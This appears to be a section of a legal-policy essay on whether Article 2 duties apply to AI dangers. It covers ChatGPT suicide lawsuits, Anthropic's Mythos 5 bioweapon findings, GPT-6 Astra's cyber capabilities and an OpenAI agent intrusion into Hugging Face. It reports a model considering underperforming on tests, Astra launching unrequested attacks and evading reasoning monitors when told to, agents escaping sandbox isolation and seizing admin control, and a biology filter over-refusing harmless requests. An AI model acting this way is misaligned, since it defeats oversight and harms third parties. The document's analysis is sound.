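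A report would give officials more time to act in some cases than in others. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that nobody alerted them or the authorities. They also say he had no history of mental health problems and had not used ChatGPT excessively, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, his messages may have been the only warning anyone could have had, and 23 days would have been enough time for an official to call the family.

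Sometimes the person in danger alerts the state herself. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that she was in "immediate danger" from a former boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not settle whether her allegations were true, but it is still a good example of a small operational measure because it restricted only one account.

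### A danger to one user or a fault in the system

The state needs to reach a particular person if the danger lies in that person's conversations. But if ChatGPT tends to give harmful replies to suicidal teenagers, the danger comes from the system, and the state may need to act against it. Identifying the exposed group would then be enough, as it was in Ümraniye and Campania.

The Raines claim there was such a fault, calling their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Eight US state attorneys general made a similar argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, reinforced users' delusions and given dangerous medical advice. Florida had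 brought a similar suit in June.

The number of lawsuits is poor evidence of a pattern, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and some of them would die by suicide whatever it replied. The eight state lawsuits are also not independent sources. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the suits are identical. Lawsuits show that a fault is possible, but not how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies or whether those replies change what people do.

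Controlled testing would be much better evidence. Independent testers could write messages as a suicidal 15-year-old might, continue some conversations for weeks, and count how often the replies were harmful. A high rate that other testers could reproduce would be comparable to the experts' inspection of the Istanbul tip. OpenAI's records could also provide evidence if a court or regulator obtained them. Clinicians could review a random sample of the conversations its software flagged, including those that ended well, to see how the model replied.

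Evidence of changes over time would also help claimants. The Raines say that Adam's messages about self-harm increased tenfold after the rule change of February 2025. A worsening illness could also explain that increase in one boy, but the same increase among thousands of teenagers would be hard to explain without the rule change. As in *Cannavacciuolo*, claimants might not need to prove that the replies caused any particular death.

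The evidence also has to match the kind of death, so proof of dangerous replies to suicidal users would not establish a danger of violence against others. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fed, killed his mother and then himself. Their estates sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to proceed, partly because whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and whether it encouraged harm to others were not necessarily the same question. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the ruling.

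Finally, the evidence has to concern the system that people are using now. Thubron reports that after the Raine lawsuit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it later relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health. Evidence of a fault in the 2025 version might support a claim about a death that year, but it could not by itself show a present and continuing risk after OpenAI changed the model.

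### How Italy and Canada responded

Italy acted against a chatbot before anyone had proved that it endangered life. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of Italian users of Replika, a virtual friend or partner. The Garante cited risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, the lack of a real age check, and replies unsuitable for children. In June 2023 it suspended the order on condition that Luka made changes. In 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros for breaches of data protection law, including the lack of age checks, and opened a new inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

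The Garante did not need to find a real and immediate risk to life, because it relied on data protection law. A claimant could cite the order to show that a European authority can halt a chatbot quickly, which would help with the sixth question. But the power depends on a breach of data protection rules, and a company might correct the breach without making its chatbot's replies any safer.

Canada focused on the company's conduct. In February 2026 the federal government demanded safety changes. OpenAI replied in its letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, promising better detection of banned users who return as well as the police contact. Altman apologised for not alerting the authorities, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for designing an unsafe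 product. The province also wants the company to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

A European state would also have to investigate such deaths, and it might struggle to get the evidence. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did give the police information about her use of ChatGPT and her second account. Investigators in a member state would need the conversations themselves to establish how immediate the risk had been, and the company holding them would often be in the United States.

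## Claude Mythos 5 and biological weapons: a finding of lethal capability before release

In the cases linked to ChatGPT, people had already died, and someone might have identified the victims in time. An AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could kill far more people, and almost anyone could be a victim, but the evidence for this danger consists of test results. Some of the most detailed results concern Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, describes what the company's testers found before release.

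Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that detected requests about risky subjects such as biology. Anthropic's own apps sent those requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of vetted partners. The US government later ordered the suspension of both versions. Anthropic ran its biology tests without the safeguards, so the results show what the underlying model can do, which is more than the public could have got from Fable 5.

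### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's safety policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Each is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain an existing type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. This would mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon, which would increase what a few capable groups could achieve.

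Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, although it says it is hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers by speeding up an expert team's work and materially raising the team's chances of success.

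The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better and more feasible plans than any team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that the model can sometimes make up for missing expertise.

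Other results suggested limits to the model's capability. It rarely produced an original idea, gave over-optimistic estimates, and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing that it was flawed. In a separate paper exercise, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. The tests could also have understated the danger, because the version used for some of them occasionally considered underperforming on harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic thought this made little difference.

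Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it reached the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, though it held its judgment on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

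Anthropic also writes the thresholds it applies. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic says the new wording, about replacing world-class specialists, only clarifies the old one, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it is narrower. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording, since Anthropic thought the model would probably help expert teams. A court applying Article 2 would not have to settle this dispute, because it could ask directly how much the model raises the chance that someone will die.

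### Thresholds as a precaution

Nobody can test these thresholds conclusively without making a weapon, so a developer has to decide what to do when its tests neither prove the danger nor rule it out. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company still applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability. Anthropic describes its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, released two months earlier, as a "precautionary decision".

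The reasoning is that wrongly treating a model as safe is a much worse mistake than wrongly treating it as dangerous, because the first may contribute to a catastrophe while the second makes life harder for legitimate researchers. The burden on researchers is still substantial. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the model was refusing too many harmless ones. Fable 5 continued to block work such as virology and toxicology.

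A precautionary classification is only weak evidence of a real risk in the legal sense. A claimant could point out that Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help amateurs make weapons, but the government could reply that the company had only failed to rule this out. If courts treated the classification as an admission, developers would also have a reason to stop making precautionary ones. The test results behind the classification are better evidence, and so are experiments that measure what people can do with AI's help.

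### The laboratory trial

The best experiment of this kind is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. Using a harmless virus, the participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

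Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is much less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit. More people with AI than without it reached almost every intermediate step, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis added after the trial, pooling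 all five tasks, suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could quickly turn a beginner into a competent virus-maker. It has little bearing on CB-2, because none of the participants were experts. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one continuous process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. On the other hand, a real attacker might have more time and practise more with the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

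The trial also cannot show what later models can do. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only after six weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 almost ten months after the trial ended. No comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. For the June card, Anthropic ran an exercise on novel chemical agents with ten chemists. Seven could use Mythos 5, and three had only the internet. Those with the model did better, but they produced only written plans.

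Mythos 5 scored 56% on a test of practical virology, against an average of 22% for human experts. The models in the trial were already beating experts on such tests, but the beginners who used them still struggled in the laboratory. A high score on a written test therefore cannot by itself show that a model would enable an attack, and that lesson, at least, probably carries over to newer models.

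### From capability to death

For someone to die, a person or group must want to cause mass death, gain access to a suitable model, get past its safeguards, succeed in making a weapon, and release it. The evidence varies greatly from step to step.

There is some evidence that people might want to use Claude to build biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around restrictions on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can lead to vaccines as well as to more dangerous viruses, and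 Anthropic did not know what the scientists intended. Across every type of harm, all but one of the misuse cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos.

Legitimate access to Mythos 5 without safeguards was hard to get, but someone could steal its weights, the files of numbers that determine how a model works, and run it without the developer's filters. In June Anthropic thought a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

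Safeguards can fail without an attack. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months the company's biological filters did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models. A contractor with bad intentions would not have had to defeat the filters during that time. The gap ended in April 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. The filters on the public product have remained strict. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocked most biology research.

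The laboratory trial and Anthropic's exercises provide mixed evidence on whether a group could make a weapon. The group would still have to decide to release the weapon, and before then it could lose its nerve, make a fatal mistake or attract police attention.

### A small risk to each person and a large one to the country

Nobody has reliable figures for these steps, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any year there is a 50% chance that a capable group is trying to make a biological weapon. Assume that such a group has an 80% chance of getting access to a suitable model, then a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 20% chance of going on to make a working weapon, and a 50% chance of releasing it and killing 10,000 people in a country of 68 million. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1% chance of such an attack each year.

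A 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly over 68 million people, that is a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million for each person, so the same danger looks serious for the country but tiny for an individual.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses different limits for the risk to an individual and the risk of a mass-fatality accident. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable for a member of the public, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The invented attack gives each person a yearly risk slightly above the acceptable level and almost seventy times below the intolerable one. For mass-fatality accidents, the regulator proposed that a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of a single event killing 50 or more people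 would be intolerable. The invented attack is fifty times more likely than that and would kill 200 times as many people. Safety analysts often lower the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, which would give 1 in a million for 10,000 deaths. The invented attack is 10,000 times more likely than that. The regulator had industrial sites in mind, so the comparison with a deliberate attack is rough.

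A claim under Article 2 normally starts with the danger to particular people, which favours the government here. In *Rabone*, experts put the risk that Melanie Rabone would take her own life at about 5% on the day she left hospital, and the Supreme Court accepted that this risk was real. That one-day risk is more than thirty thousand times greater than 1.5 in a million.

There is a reasonable argument against calculating the risk in this way. In the cases about prisoners on leave, each passer-by faced a tiny risk, yet the European Court of Human Rights still examined whether the authorities should have let the prisoner out. It considered how dangerous he was, without dividing that danger by the population of the city. On that approach, the relevant figure for the AI system would be the 1% chance of an attack, which is not obviously remote or fanciful. This approach seems better when the source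 of the danger is clearly identified, because otherwise a danger would become less real as more people were exposed to it. Even so, on the British reading, the 10,000 possible deaths would not turn a remote chance into a real one.

The calculation also has to account for what the group could have done without the model. Suppose its chance of making the weapon would have been 14% instead of 20%, roughly the 1.4-fold difference that Hong and colleagues estimated for beginners. The chance of an attack by that route would then have been 0.7%, so withdrawing the model would avoid about 30 of the 100 expected deaths. That might still be a strong reason to act, but a state deciding whether suspension was a reasonable measure would have to weigh those 30 deaths against the medical research it would lose.

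### What would make the risk immediate

European governments could hardly claim not to know about the finding, since Anthropic published it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5 before release, though its own tests reported in the card covered cyberattacks and the model's general behaviour, not biology. The danger also has a specific source, since it comes from one named model. The claim is weakest on the first step of the chain, because no public evidence shows that a capable group is trying to make a weapon with Mythos 5 or a model like it. Doubts about whether such a group could succeed mainly affect how likely an attack is, while the lack of a known attacker keeps the risk from being immediate.

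The main difference from the rubbish tip in Istanbul, where an explosion needed only a spark, is that several people would have to decide to make a biological weapon and keep working on it, perhaps for months. A court could accept that the capability is present and continuing, but *Osman* and *Opuz* suggest that when the danger comes from human violence, the authorities need some sign that a particular person or group intends it.

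Intelligence that a skilled group was seeking the model's help with a weapon would be that sign. The case would be close to an ordinary *Osman* claim, and the police would have suspects to arrest. Evidence that such a group had stolen the weights would be even stronger, because it would show both that the group had access to the model and that the safeguards had failed.

A theft or leak of the model's weights without a known attacker is harder to classify. If anyone could run a model as capable as Mythos 5 without safeguards, the danger would be lasting, more like that of the tip, and there could be very many possible attackers. But a government could no longer remove the danger by ordering the developer to switch the model off, because copies would remain in use. The most effective measure, better protection of the weights, has to come before the risk is immediate, so it fits better under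 the state's regulatory duties.

A new laboratory trial could also change the assessment. If beginners using a model from 2026 completed the core tasks 40% of the time and those without it still managed only about 6%, the government could no longer rely on the difficulty of the laboratory work. That result would mean that far more people might become attackers, though it would not identify any of them, and a court might then accept less evidence about any particular person's intentions. The Court has already moved some way in that direction in a firearms case about the Finnish school shooting.

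## GPT-6 Astra and cyberattack: strong evidence of capability, an indirect route to death

The biological danger from Mythos 5 lacks a known attacker, but criminals already break into the computers of hospitals, schools and government departments, and some now use AI to do it. A cyberattack disables or corrupts computers, so it kills only indirectly, if patients then miss care they need or a machine does something dangerous. The best-documented AI system capable of such attacks is GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

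### From Mythos Preview to Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family as Mythos 5, but withheld it from general release, claiming it was too powerful (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). No model had completed the attack before, and AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours.

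In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It had also finished a second simulation, focused on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), in three of ten attempts. This matters for Article 2 because an attack on machinery could kill more directly than an attack on records. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

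OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra in August. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a capability threshold called High, which earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had reached, and a higher one called Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

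On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to test the model with government agencies. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said Astra had reached the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

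The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. The version for these customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

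OpenAI's position in September is more useful to a claimant than its position in August. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had the capability, which was a precautionary judgment like Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5 as able to help amateurs make weapons. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra did have it. But the Critical threshold measures skill at attacking computer systems, and neither of its conditions mentions a death.

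### What outside testers found

Independent tests mostly support OpenAI's assessment. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts at hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular classes as elite.

AISI published results from its hardest cybersecurity simulation on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulated network was much better protected than the one Mythos Preview attacked in April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful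 run as $429 for Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

These results also have limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. However, AISI thought the model could do better with a human guiding it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one. It still warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

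Astra might also attack without a criminal asking it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's 28 September finding that Astra completed attacks nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off in these simulations. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and said it was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both findings could be accurate because they come from different tests, but their disagreement makes it hard to rely on either as a prediction. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

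### How a cyberattack can kill

On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which carries out blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so the attackers can demand payment. The two worst-affected hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Hospitals could not match patients' blood at the usual speed, so the National Health Service (NHS) appealed for donors of type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients.

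A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust's investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

The link between cyberattack and death was weaker in Düsseldorf. In September 2020 ransomware disabled much of the city's university hospital, which stopped taking emergency patients. An ambulance had to take a critically ill 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died. Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide, but in November they concluded that they could not show that the delay had caused her death, because she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway. Some news reports had already called hers the first death caused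 by a cyberattack, and people still repeat the claim.

In both cities, the attack was suspected of contributing to a death by delaying treatment for someone who was already ill. The investigators reached different conclusions partly because the London trust wanted to know what had contributed to a death, whereas the German prosecutors needed to prove a crime. An Article 2 claim would depend instead on the danger beforehand, and under *Cannavacciuolo* good evidence of a danger to a hospital's patients might be enough without proof of what caused one patient's death.

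Such evidence is easier to find across many attacks. Claire McGlave and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. They counted only patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, so the total was probably higher. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 attacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. The disruption included diverted ambulances and cancelled operations.

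A cyberattack could also threaten life more directly. ETV Bharat's *Cyberattack Hits French Blood Bank Site But No Blood Products Were Compromised* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026, attackers who had attacked a supplier of refrigeration equipment raised the temperature settings at three French storage sites for blood plasma. Alarms alerted the staff, who saved all the plasma. If the alarms had failed, hospitals might have run short of plasma for transfusions. French authorities have not said that the attackers used AI.

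### What Astra adds to the danger

Criminals attacked Synnovis and the Düsseldorf hospital without known help from a frontier AI system. To show that Astra itself poses a real risk to patients, a claimant would therefore need evidence of how much it adds to the existing danger.

Some evidence concerns AI in general. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The weaknesses exploited were not new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. Also in September, a ransomware gang attacked a group of British schools. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* reports that researchers at the security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had set the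 goals while an AI model did much of the mechanical work.

Astra came out in September too, but the timing is weak evidence that it was responsible. Neither the NCSC nor Bitdefender is reported to have named it, and the public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests. The British government has not identified the AI tools that Prime Minister Andy Burnham believes attackers used against the Department for Work and Pensions in November.

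The NCSC's findings also suggest that the skills that took Astra over the Critical threshold may matter less for hospitals than one might expect. OpenAI's definition concerns unknown flaws and well-protected targets, but the Düsseldorf attackers used a flaw that Germany's cybersecurity agency had publicly warned about eight months earlier. An attacker trying to disable a badly maintained hospital network may only need a cheap and persistent model, and AISI's April results suggest that models weaker than Astra could already do much of this work once they had access.

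Astra's particular abilities would matter more for well-defended hospitals. If a criminal could use Astra to find unknown flaws, regular maintenance would no longer be enough, because a hospital can repair a flaw only once somebody knows about it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so this part of the risk is hard to estimate.

The NCSC expects the danger to grow. In a report on 3 November, it judged that AI-powered malicious software was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is more precise than one that AI will escape human control, because it includes a date, a country and a method. But it doesn't specify a target or an attacker, and infrastructure includes much besides hospitals, so the risk to patients at any particular hospital is still diffuse.

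### Whether filters and limited access are enough

A criminal who wanted to attack a hospital with Astra would have to get past several safeguards. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, uses software to detect them, and monitors accounts for suspicious activity. In tests with attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to stop. An attacker can keep trying, although repeated attempts should make the account easier to spot.

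These are OpenAI's own figures, and AISI's attack tests cannot confirm them because AISI switched the filters off. The British government also has reason to be sceptical of filters in general, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for getting round the strongest defences AI companies then used. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences, so the technique may no longer work.

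To guard against unrequested attacks, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. But its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted. Other OpenAI agents had already broken into a real company's systems in July, without Astra's involvement. The company later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

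On the public evidence, the filters and limited access probably keep the risk from Astra below the Article 2 threshold. Nobody has reported a criminal using it against a health service, and someone determined to attack a hospital has easier tools. The assessment would change if a reliable way round the filters began to circulate among ransomware gangs, or if someone stole the model's weights. It would change most if investigators found that a gang had used Astra to attack a hospital, because they would then know the system and the route, and have proof that its safeguards had failed.

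Limiting access may only delay the risk, however. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models as capable as Astra will be available between January and April 2027. AISI's estimate comes from models weaker than Astra, and developers might decide not to publish their most dangerous models. But if one developer did publish a model as capable as Astra, withdrawing Astra would achieve little, just as it would be too late to switch off Mythos 5 if its weights had already leaked.

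### Which patients, and when

Hospital patients are probably too broad a group on their own, because almost everyone becomes one at some point and an attacker could choose any hospital in Europe. A claimant who argued only that AI makes cyberattacks more likely, and that cyberattacks can kill patients, would be describing a diffuse risk.

The main obstacle is that a laboratory's patients are in danger only if someone attacks it, whereas the residents of Campania lived with the pollution every day. The claim would need to show that something about the laboratory itself already exposed its patients to danger. The number of people matters less, because around two million people live in the boroughs that Synnovis served, fewer than in the affected part of Campania.

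Suppose inspectors found that a particular laboratory was using software with a flaw that criminals were exploiting elsewhere, and that the hospitals it served had no other way to get urgent blood results. The inspectors could then say where the danger was, how it might kill, and that the people exposed were patients who needed urgent tests at those hospitals. The risk would be present and continuing for as long as the flaw remained, rather like the methane in the Istanbul tip. A court would still have to decide whether an attack was likely enough. Evidence that gangs were searching for laboratories with this flaw would help the claimants a great deal.

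The threshold is much easier to meet once attackers are inside a network. The intruders in the British schools were active for about nine days. A state agency that detected a similar intrusion at a hospital could identify the hospital and how many patients it had, and might have several days to act. It could isolate the affected systems, send ambulances elsewhere and arrange for other laboratories to test blood. These would be operational measures in the usual sense, and the agency could take them whether the intruders were using Astra, another AI model or no AI.

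### What the British government knew and could do

The evidence that a state knew of the risk is stronger here than in any earlier case. In Tumbler Ridge the most important information was in OpenAI's files, and Anthropic did most of the biological testing of Mythos 5 itself. AISI, a government body, tested Astra before its public release and published the results. It also had direct experience of the danger, because AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests in July. The British government could not plausibly say it was unaware of what such models can do. Other governments could read the published results, as they could with Mythos 5.

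But AISI's results show what Astra can do, while Article 2 requires knowledge of a risk to life. A minister who knows that Astra can break into a simulated network still does not know which hospital is in danger.

Other public bodies might hold the missing information. An NHS trust may know that a supplier's systems are out of date, while the NCSC knows which flaws criminals are using and AISI knows how quickly an AI model could exploit them. The European Court of Human Rights treats all of these bodies as part of the same state, so a claimant could argue that together they knew enough, or should have shared what they knew. The Court would probably want evidence that somebody had a reason to connect the information before the attack. In *Öneryıldız*, by contrast, a single expert report had described the whole danger, and the authorities concerned had received it.

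The government could also take measures that did not involve OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the December results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, take offline any old systems they cannot protect, and make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, acknowledged that none of this was new and said the necessary tools already existed.

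These measures suit the danger much better than suspending Astra would. They would protect patients against criminals who use other models or no AI, whereas a suspension would leave the hospitals' weaknesses in place and might take a useful tool away from the people repairing them. The Court would give a government wide latitude over how to spend a limited health budget, so a hospital's failure to buy the best available protection would not by itself breach Article 2. A failure to fix a known and serious flaw in a laboratory that performs urgent tests would be harder to defend, especially where the state runs the hospitals that depend on it. In such a claim, AISI's findings would matter mainly for how quickly the authorities had to act. If an AI model can exploit a flaw within hours for a few hundred dollars, a delay in repairing it becomes unreasonable much sooner.

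## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face: what a serious incident proves

AISI saw Astra launch unrequested attacks only in simulations. In July 2026 other OpenAI models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and data. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks without a person directing every step. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, but the attack matters for Article 2 because a government can no longer assume that AI agents break into systems without permission only in simulations.

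### From a test to a real intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that only a few staff used and that it never meant to release. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of their usual safeguards and relied on isolating them from the internet.

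The isolation had already failed several times, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

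Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private code and some internal data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and data that the public uses.

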